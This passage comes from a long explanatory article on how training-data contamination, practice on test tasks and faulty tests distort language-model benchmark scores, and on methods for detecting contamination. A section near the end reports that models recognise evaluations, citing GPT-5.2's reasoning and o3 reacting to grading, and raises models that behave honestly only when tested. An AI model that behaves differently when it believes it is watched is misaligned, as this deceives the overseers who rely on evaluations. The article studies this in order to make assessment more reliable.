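Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", in which the model improves on the benchmark but not at the broader skill. Their evidence that the broader skill didn't improve is weak. The model's score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28%, but guessing would give 24%, so the test was probably too hard to show an improvement. Some of the gain may also have come from imitating a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers that Olmo 3 trained on.

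Results differed on the other benchmarks. With MBPP, exact copies added about 17 points on the seen half and two on the unseen half, while reworded versions added nine and seven. The reworded versions also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, a gain that looks more like real learning. With ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewording barely helped, and one form of it lowered the scores.

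The team then tested a more realistic level of exposure. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and included duplicates of half the MuSR questions at that rate in a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the set, three models of seven to nine billion parameters scored between 10 and 11 points higher on the unseen half of the questions than models trained without the duplicates.

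The "realistic" rate of duplicates came from a much simpler benchmark, because Olmo 3's post-training data contained no duplicates of MuSR, so the label is generous. More than half of Olmo 3's 11-point gap appeared because the clean model got worse late in training. The experiment shows that a modest number of reworded questions in post-training can raise a small model's score by a lot, but it doesn't show that this happened to any particular model on the market.

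### Practice on the test task

Training can also prepare a model for a benchmark without including the benchmark's questions or near copies of them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data, or try several mixtures of web text and keep the one with the best benchmark results.

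Some researchers openly select training data that resembles benchmark questions, and they don't regard this as cheating. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, describes how to score documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on the highest-scoring tenth.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which have only been pre-trained, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on the exam benchmark MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

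The researchers then gave all 56 models the same fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that chance could explain. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

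The newer models might instead have memorised MMLU, so the researchers changed its format. MMLU normally lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. In the "cloze" format, the tester shows no list and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models' lead fell from seven points to less than one. If they had memorised the answers, they should have kept more of their lead.

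The same effect appeared in reverse on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models did no better than older ones in the cloze format but led by 11 or 12 points when the researchers added lettered options. The newer models seem to be better at answering lettered questions without knowing much more.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. The researchers similarly propose giving all models identical training for a task before comparing them on it.

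Practice has diminishing returns, so if every model gets enough of it, the practice that some had earlier stops making much difference to their scores. A tester therefore doesn't need to know what was in the models' training data to compare them. The researchers checked this by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the test task, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. After the copies and the originals were given the same further training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

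Giving the models equal preparation also changed how the model families ranked. Beforehand, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Meta's Llama 2, and EleutherAI's Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the scores of all three followed nearly the same line when plotted against computing power. The improvement since November 2023 in the accuracy developers got from a given amount of computing looked about one-sixth as large.

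*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports a larger test that fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models from 0.52 to 0.76, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after.

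More agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, because fine-tuning could also hide real differences between models, such as one family being better at mathematics. But how well a model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning was a good guide to its rank afterwards, which suggests that the rankings reflect something the models already had.

Equal preparation requires fine-tuning every model in the comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model. Testers can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer offers this as a service, and only with the settings the developer allows. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours of high-end chip time, which is little compared with pre-training them.

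It also requires enough suitable practice questions, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt considered only benchmarks that came with at least 1,000. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning version that needs no such training set. This version made the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, much more similar, but it still changes the model's weights, so it doesn't solve the problem of closed models.

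Extra training on practice problems isn't designed to remove memorised test answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, though, fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently by overwriting what they had memorised. Nobody has shown that this would happen reliably in a large model.

The adjusted score is more useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, because it compares models after equal preparation. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs the unadjusted score, which shows how well the model performs now, even if it does well because it had more preparation.

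Hardt, who worked on both studies, believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), which quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In his essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he likens a model that practised more to a student who crammed for the exam, and recommends equal fine-tuning as the correction. This approach addresses secrecy by making the training data matter less. A closed developer could help by letting testers fine-tune its models, without publishing any data.

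### Newly written mirror tests

If testers can't fine-tune a model, they can write new questions that match an old benchmark and see whether the score drops. The best-known of these mirror tests, GSM1k (2024), imitates GSM8K. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mistral model lost 13% on a clean mirror of GSM8K. The GSM1k team reported little or no drop for the leading models of the time.

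A more recent test, MaxxBench, applies the idea to software engineering. Lo and Lo (2026) took 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, altered the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison in November with two recent models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

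These drops are large, but contamination may not explain all of them. An extra requirement can make a task harder for any model, and the comparison includes no model known never to have seen the originals. If such a model also lost ten points, exposure would account for only a few of the points the others lost. The two models stayed in the same order, though Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. Chance could easily produce a change that small with 89 tasks.

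### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

Exposure to test material can inflate scores and put models in the wrong order, but these errors don't always occur together. If exposure adds ten points to every model's score, all the scores are wrong but the ranking is right. If it adds three points to only the top model's score, and that model leads by two, its score is nearly right but the ranking is wrong. Inflated scores matter most to people deciding whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous or good enough for a job, while wrong rankings matter most to people choosing between models.

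*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four recent open-weight base models on 20 benchmarks and counted a question as leaked if the model wrote it out in full, with its answer, without having been shown it. By this measure, 96% of HumanEval had leaked to Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, but only 9% to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

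| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's drop from first place to last doesn't mean it is the weakest of the four, because the recalculation assumes it would have failed every leaked question, including those it could have solved anyway. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6 to 14.2 because 85.4% of the questions leaked. Yet those figures imply that it correctly answered about 97% of the questions that hadn't leaked. On GSM8K, it got about 86% of the unleaked questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones.

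The other questions may also have leaked, so those figures don't establish that the leak had little effect. The team counted only complete matches, and a model that can recite most of a test has probably trained on the rest of it. As with the GPQA leak in Soofi S, finding the leaked questions doesn't show how much they raised the score.

There is reasonable evidence that exposure has inflated the strongest models' scores on some public benchmarks. According to Bordt and colleagues, Meta estimated that exposure may have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on the commonsense test PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Some of that estimated gain may be because the exposed questions were easier. The experiments that added test questions to training data all used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect on leading models is still unknown.

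The evidence of wrong rankings is strong for open-weight models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 models post-trained for instructions or conversation as in base models. But their largest base model had 70 billion parameters, and nobody has published a similar comparison of the leading closed models. The closed models' rankings could well be wrong where the leads are small, since differences in preparation moved scores by 7 to 19 points in the older models. The developers of the closed models could find out by letting each other's testers, or an assessor they all trust, fine-tune the models on the same questions.

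## What outsiders can detect without the training data

If outsiders could tell from a model's behaviour whether it had trained on a benchmark, readers could check its scores even when the developer kept the training data secret. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect such training. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports on whether particular models or text collections contained particular benchmarks, and separates methods that search the training data from methods that test the model itself.

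Some tests need only a model's answers, some need token probabilities, and some use reasoning text or other internals. Sainz and colleagues point out that a method for closed models will usually work on open-weight ones too, but not the reverse. Outsiders therefore have the fewest methods for checking leading closed models.

### Asking a model to recite the test

The simplest check is to give the model the beginning of a test question and ask for the rest. If it continues the baker question word for word, including the seven trays and the bags of six, it has almost certainly trained on that text. Researchers tried this on GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the comparison that put HumanEval leakage into ERNIE at 96% also relied on recitation.

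Multiple-choice questions allow a variation called TS-Guessing, in which the tester hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Even a model that can work out the right answer can't work out which wrong answers the author wrote, so an exact match suggests that the question was in its training data.

A model can sometimes recite a benchmark item without having been trained on the benchmark. If a reading benchmark quotes a famous speech, the model may have learned the speech from another source. It may also be able to complete a short question in a standard format from its first half.

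Failure to recite a test question is much weaker evidence about whether a model trained on it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) note in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that recitation tests require strong memorisation, and a model can gain from a test question long before it can write the question out. Bordt and colleagues found large gains on multiple-choice questions after training on only four copies. A model may also have trained on a reworded question without seeing the original, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce documents.

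### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues found a way to get stronger evidence from token probabilities. Benchmark builders usually publish their questions in a single file, in an arbitrary order. The baker question might come just before one about trains, but it could equally well have come 600 places later. Statisticians call a collection exchangeable if every order of its items is equally likely.

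Unless a model was trained on the file, there is no reason for it to give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If it was, it may have learned that the train question follows the baker question, and will then give the published order a higher probability.

The tester first computes the log probability of the whole file in its published order, which means adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. The tester then shuffles the questions *m* times and does the same for each shuffled file. The result is a p-value:

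p = (number of shuffled orders that score higher than the published order + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the tester tries 99 shuffled orders and none scores as high as the published one, p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first only one time in 100. If 30 of the shuffled orders scored higher, p would be 0.31, which is not evidence that the model had seen the file.

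This test is attractive because its false positive rate is known. A tester who reports contamination only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of models that never saw the file.

With 99 shuffles, however, p can't go below 0.01, and the model has to process the entire benchmark again for each extra shuffle. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that cuts the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles only within each block. For each block, it computes

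*s* = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

If the model wasn't trained on the file, these differences should average about zero. A t-test checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain, and gives the result as a p-value. Even a slight bias toward the published order can produce an extremely small p-value if it recurs across 50 blocks.

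To measure the test's sensitivity, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens, which included known numbers of copies of ten test sets. The block version missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets at two copies, and the team put the detection threshold at about four.

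When Oren and colleagues tried the test on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two older models, they found little sign that any had been trained on exact copies of eight popular benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the easier part of the science test ARC. The team advised caution even about this result, because one of the roughly thirty tests it ran could produce a low p-value by chance.

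The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. Some benchmarks number their questions or put similar ones together, and a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU were not in arbitrary order. Benchmark builders can prevent the problem by shuffling their questions once before publication and saying that they did, which takes almost no effort and requires no help from developers.

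A more serious limitation is that the test can detect only copies in the published order. A model doesn't learn that order if a developer shuffles the questions into a large set of practice tasks, or if the model sees only a single question that somebody copied to a blog. A high p-value is therefore reasonable evidence that a model didn't train on several copies of the benchmark file, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of exposure.

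### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they trained on, so the simplest method flags any text with a high probability. But models also give high probabilities to predictable text they did not train on, so this method can wrongly flag it.

Researchers have tried to correct for this. The Min-K% method uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, because those are the ones it could not have predicted. Another compares the model's probabilities with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text, because predictable text shrinks more.

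The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a method scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods, which trains many additional models for comparison. On models of up to one billion parameters, it did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders also can't afford to train comparison models for a leading commercial model.

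*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To accuse a developer convincingly, the accuser must show that the method would rarely flag a text that the model had not trained on. That would take versions of the same model trained without the text, which outsiders can't produce. The ordering test avoids this problem because the shuffled files serve as the comparison. The paper accepts a few other kinds of proof, including successful recitation and random strings that the owner of a text planted in it beforehand.

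### CoDeC

One question provides only weak evidence, but a benchmark has hundreds, and newer methods combine the evidence from them. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method developed at Nvidia that checks how the probability a model assigns to a question changes when another question from the same benchmark comes before it.

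Suppose the tokens of the baker question have an average log probability of −2.1 when the model reads the question alone, and −1.8 when it reads the train question first. The train question has helped, perhaps by showing the model what sort of problem to expect. If the average had dropped to −2.3 instead, the baker question would count towards the CoDeC score, which is the percentage of questions whose probability falls. Zawalski and colleagues argue that a model that has already trained on the benchmark gains little from an example, and that the example may disrupt its memory of the next question.

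In tests on 13 models with published training data, CoDeC distinguished whole datasets the models had seen from ones they hadn't with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. A hundred questions were enough for a stable score. The CoDeC paper recommends treating scores above 80% as a warning. Most of the more than 40 recent models it examined scored well below that on popular benchmarks.

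Zawalski and colleagues say that training on material similar to a benchmark can cause a high score, so a high score does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data. After they trained a model on some MMLU questions, it also had a high score on MMLU questions it had not seen. The score might therefore help show whether a model practised a benchmark's format, but not whether it saw the answers.

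### Error rates in realistic audits

The datasets in that test were also fairly easy to tell apart, because many of the unseen ones were recent news or new benchmarks, which differ from the training data in other ways too. An auditor's problem is usually harder. Many benchmarks come with practice questions that developers may legitimately train on, and the auditor has to find out whether the model also trained on the very similar test questions.

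Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other methods on problems of this sort. They compared the methods' results on 25 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, with what was known about the training data. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). The table shows the totals for each method.

| Method | What it compares | Correct verdicts |
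|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect questions with similar questions that the model has not seen | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect text with imitations written by a language model | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | Each question's probability with and without another question before it | 71 of 144 (49%) |

CoDeC's figure is low partly because the team did not count inconclusive scores, those between 60% and 80%, as correct. But it also failed on a simple test with no inconclusive scores. The team gave it text from four sources. Half the text from each source had been used to train the Pythia models, and the other half had been held back. CoDeC flagged both halves of every source as training data for all four model sizes, so it was right exactly half the time.

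LLM Dataset Inference did much better on that test, with 28 correct verdicts out of 32. It did worse on OLMo 2, whose developers trained it on GSM8K's practice questions but not on questions from MMLU or the reading test DROP. The method flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks as training data, for all three sizes of the model. Zarzecki and colleagues think it may have picked up differences in difficulty or style between the practice questions and the test questions it compared them with. Answering "not trained on" every time would have been right in 15 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases, compared with 12 for LLM Dataset Inference and nine for CoDeC.

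The method also made the opposite mistake, failing to detect that seven medical models had trained on the practice questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is meant for cases where no unseen questions are available, but its imitations were too easy to tell from real text. With a generator trained on far more text, the team raised the number of correct verdicts on the Pythia test from 12 to 23 out of 32. A benchmark of a thousand questions contains too little text to train such a generator.

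Zarzecki and colleagues used the methods' default settings, so an expert might get better results by adjusting them. However, an auditor who doesn't know the right answers would have trouble telling which adjustments helped. The team sees some value in using CoDeC to compare many models on one benchmark and look for outliers, but concludes that none of the methods can replace disclosure of where the training data came from.

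### Translated test questions

A model may also gain from seeing a test question during training in a form that the detection methods can't recognise. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on MMLU practice questions in English, then repeated the training with Arabic translations of the test questions added. They tested the models in English and checked for signs of exposure with TS-Guessing and Min-K%++, a newer version of Min-K%.

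| Model | English MMLU score without the translations | Score with all of them | AUC of Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 0.39 |

All four scores rose, but Min-K%++ did worse than guessing on every model. TS-Guessing showed a clear effect only in Llama, which often gave the position an answer had held before the testers shuffled the options.

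Some of the gain may have come simply from more training, since the models trained on the translations saw more text overall. Abbas and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the extra text was Arabic but unrelated to the test. Gemma's scores also stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, but Mistral's rose by 11 points, which is harder to dismiss.

As another check, the team proposes asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model gives the same answer. Agreement rose from 27% to 85% in Gemma but only from 24% to 31% in Mistral, which gained the most points. A model that has learned the subject will also tend to give the same answer in each language, so the check can't distinguish memorization from knowledge.

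Reasoning models are even harder to audit. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that ten detection methods became less reliable on these models after further training, and in some cases were barely better than guessing.

### Which interfaces still give token probabilities

The ordering test and CoDeC need the probabilities that a model assigns to text the tester supplies, in this case the benchmark's questions. Commercial interfaces generally report probabilities only for text that the model writes. A tester can use these to measure the model's confidence in an answer, but not to score a benchmark file.

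Even those probabilities are becoming harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, customers can get them from GPT-5.2 only with reasoning turned off, and requests for them from the original GPT-5 models produce an error. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tried GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still received probabilities for the tokens the model chose, but some requests for the most likely alternatives failed. OpenAI has since released successors to these models and will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

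Google introduced the logprobs feature for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. Dong (2025) told developers in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Google has since removed the feature from newer models. A customer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

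One reason developers restrict access to token probabilities is that they can help competitors distill a model. These restrictions prevent outsiders from running the most rigorous detection methods on most of the closed models whose scores attract the most attention, though outsiders can still run them on open-weight models. An assessor working inside a developer could run them on its closed models if the developer agreed.

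Outsiders are also losing a way to fine-tune OpenAI's models. OpenAI has already closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new jobs on it. Testers will then be unable to use it to give OpenAI's models the equal preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

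A model's reasoning text can contain clues that its final answer doesn't. OpenAI found one while studying SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before programmers fixed the problem. It then writes its own fix, which has to pass tests it can't see.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, and companies then quoted scores on it when they launched new models. By early 2026 the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

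The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning text included the setting's name and a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. This information apparently came from Django's release notes. Customers can't see the model's full reasoning, so they would have seen only a correct solution to a hard task.

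This was derivative contamination, because the release notes are ordinary documentation and not part of the benchmark. Searching the training data for the task description would not have found them.

OpenAI then checked whether other models had memorised the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's identification number, its description, the programmers' original fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. One AI judge rated how much the other model had revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

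The models it tested were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all of them had memorised parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a task description, produced the exact fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that the programmers had changed in another task, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and wrote out details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

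The Gemini example is the most convincing. A good programmer could guess much of the fix from GPT-5.2's fragment, which specified that the software shouldn't query a database when the username is missing. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score, so the audit proves that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but readers can't use it to correct the scores.

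OpenAI's investigation only partly supports the case for access to internals. Reasoning text that outsiders could not see gave OpenAI a reason to investigate. But the investigation used only prompts, answers and public benchmark files, so an outsider with enough money could have done the same. A well-designed recitation test can evidently find contamination in leading closed models, at least when they have memorised a task this thoroughly.

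### Tests that rejected correct answers

OpenAI's audit also found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, a problem unrelated to secrecy. These were tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a change to the programming tool pylint, and its tests required a function called "get_annotation". A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

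These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 found hard. They amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a good programmer could fail through no fault of their own.

Faulty tests that reject some correct solutions also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has seen the original fix can reproduce the function name "get_annotation", while a model that hasn't could match it only by chance. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, and gives this as the reason.

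OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI's automated probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. But within eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

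Some of the faults make the benchmark too hard, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading. Others make it too easy, because the tests don't check everything the task requires and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this second kind as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

OpenAI's figures imply that models were passing many of the broken tasks. The top-scoring model's 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Only about 30 of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, so it must also have passed at least about 26 whose faults should have made them harder. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the rest of the code or remembered them from training, but we can't tell which from the pass rate.

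Publishing the training data might settle that last question, but it would not have repaired the tests in either benchmark. The benchmarks' builders could have found most of these faults by having programmers attempt the tasks without seeing the original fixes. OpenAI notes that AI models now make this checking much cheaper.

### Models that recognise a test

The reasoning text that showed GPT-5.2's knowledge of Django also included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model was treating the task as a test rather than a request from someone who needed working software.

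Whether a model recognises a test matters more for its safety score than for its programming score. A model that tries harder because it expects hidden tests still has the ability that its programming score measures. But if a model is honest only when it recognises a test, a high honesty score is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users. Contamination makes recognition more likely, because a model that can recite a benchmark's tasks can probably also recognise them.

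An outsider who sees only the final answers usually can't tell whether a model recognised the test. Reasoning text can reveal it, but not reliably. A model may respond to being graded without mentioning it, as o3 did in the study by Højmark and colleagues.

An assessor who can read the model's activations doesn't need to rely on the model's written output. The assessor could look for a pattern of activations that appears during tests but not during ordinary use, suppress that pattern, and run the safety test again. If the model then behaved worse, its original score probably depended on recognising the test. The assessor would also have to suppress some unrelated patterns for comparison, because interfering with a model's activations can change its behaviour for other reasons.

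## Whether secret or new test questions can replace disclosure

Outsiders can rarely prove what a closed model trained on, so many benchmark builders try to write tests that it can't have seen. They keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, or mark their files so that developers can leave them out of training. If these precautions worked well enough, readers could trust a score without knowing anything about the training data.

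### Marking, hiding and replacing questions

A canary string is a unique code that a benchmark's builders put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. A canary can also expose a leak, since a model that writes out the code has probably trained on a document that contained it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice.

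The code protects only the copies that include it. Someone who posts the baker question on a blog will probably leave the canary out, and the filter will miss the post. Zhang and colleagues add that the sources behind a benchmark usually don't contain the canary, and that a model may have learned the code from a page that mentions it but has no test questions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes a more basic weakness, that a developer who wants to train on the test can ignore the code. Canaries therefore help careful developers avoid training on the test by accident, but outsiders don't know whether a developer filtered for them unless it says so.

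A private test set relies less on the developer's cooperation. The benchmark's builder keeps the questions secret and publishes only the scores. For example, the reading test SQuAD has a hidden test set, and the data company Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL. Some builders publish part of a benchmark and hold back the rest to compare a model's scores on the two parts.

Other builders publish their questions but keep writing new ones, as LiveBench does every month. A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its data. This protection ends when developers train new models on more recent text, so the builder has to keep writing new questions. Changing the questions also makes progress harder to measure. If a model scores 70% in March and its successor scores 75% on different questions in September, the successor may be better or the questions may be easier.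 The builder can find out by giving the older model the September questions, if the developer still offers that model.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that benchmark builders keep questions secret until the test and replace a fixed share of them after each round. Builders could then publish the retired questions for outsiders to examine. They would also publish a hash of each question in advance, so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

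Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set stops only direct contamination, one of their five types. The table extends their analysis to canaries and renewed questions.

| Type of contamination | Canary string | Private test set | Renewed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (the questions themselves) | Works if the copy carries the code and the developer filters for it | Works while the questions stay secret | Works for models whose training ended before the questions existed |
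| Derivative (the material behind the questions) | No protection | No protection | Works only if the source material is new too |
| Temporal (later knowledge of the outcome) | No protection | No protection | Works if nobody knew the outcome when training ended |
| Distributional (practice on the same pattern) | No protection | No protection | No protection if the new questions follow the old pattern |
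| Acquired (answers found during the test) | No protection | No protection if the answers are within the model's reach | No protection if the answers are within the model's reach |

Secrecy can make temporal contamination worse, because it encourages builders to reuse questions for years. For example, a private question from 2024 about a gene nobody had yet identified gets easier with each new generation of models once researchers announce the discovery.

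### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Readers of a private benchmark have to trust its builder. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the builder alone controls the questions, the scoring and who may take the test. In their example, models A and B can each solve half of all the tasks in some field. If the builder uses only tasks that A solves and B fails, A will score 100% and B zero. Outsiders who could read the questions might discover the bias, but with a private test they see only the two scores.

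They also have to trust what the builder tells them about who else has the questions. The best-known case of this problem is FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. The best models of the time solved under 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25%.

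Most people didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. The exception was a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI was still finalising when it published the explanation. OpenAI would receive the statements of these problems but not the solutions.

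The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. It then disclosed the partnership without saying that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them. Fortune (2025) reported that the full arrangement came out after a contractor complained online that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Even under the contract, Epoch AI could have told them that an AI company was the sponsor.

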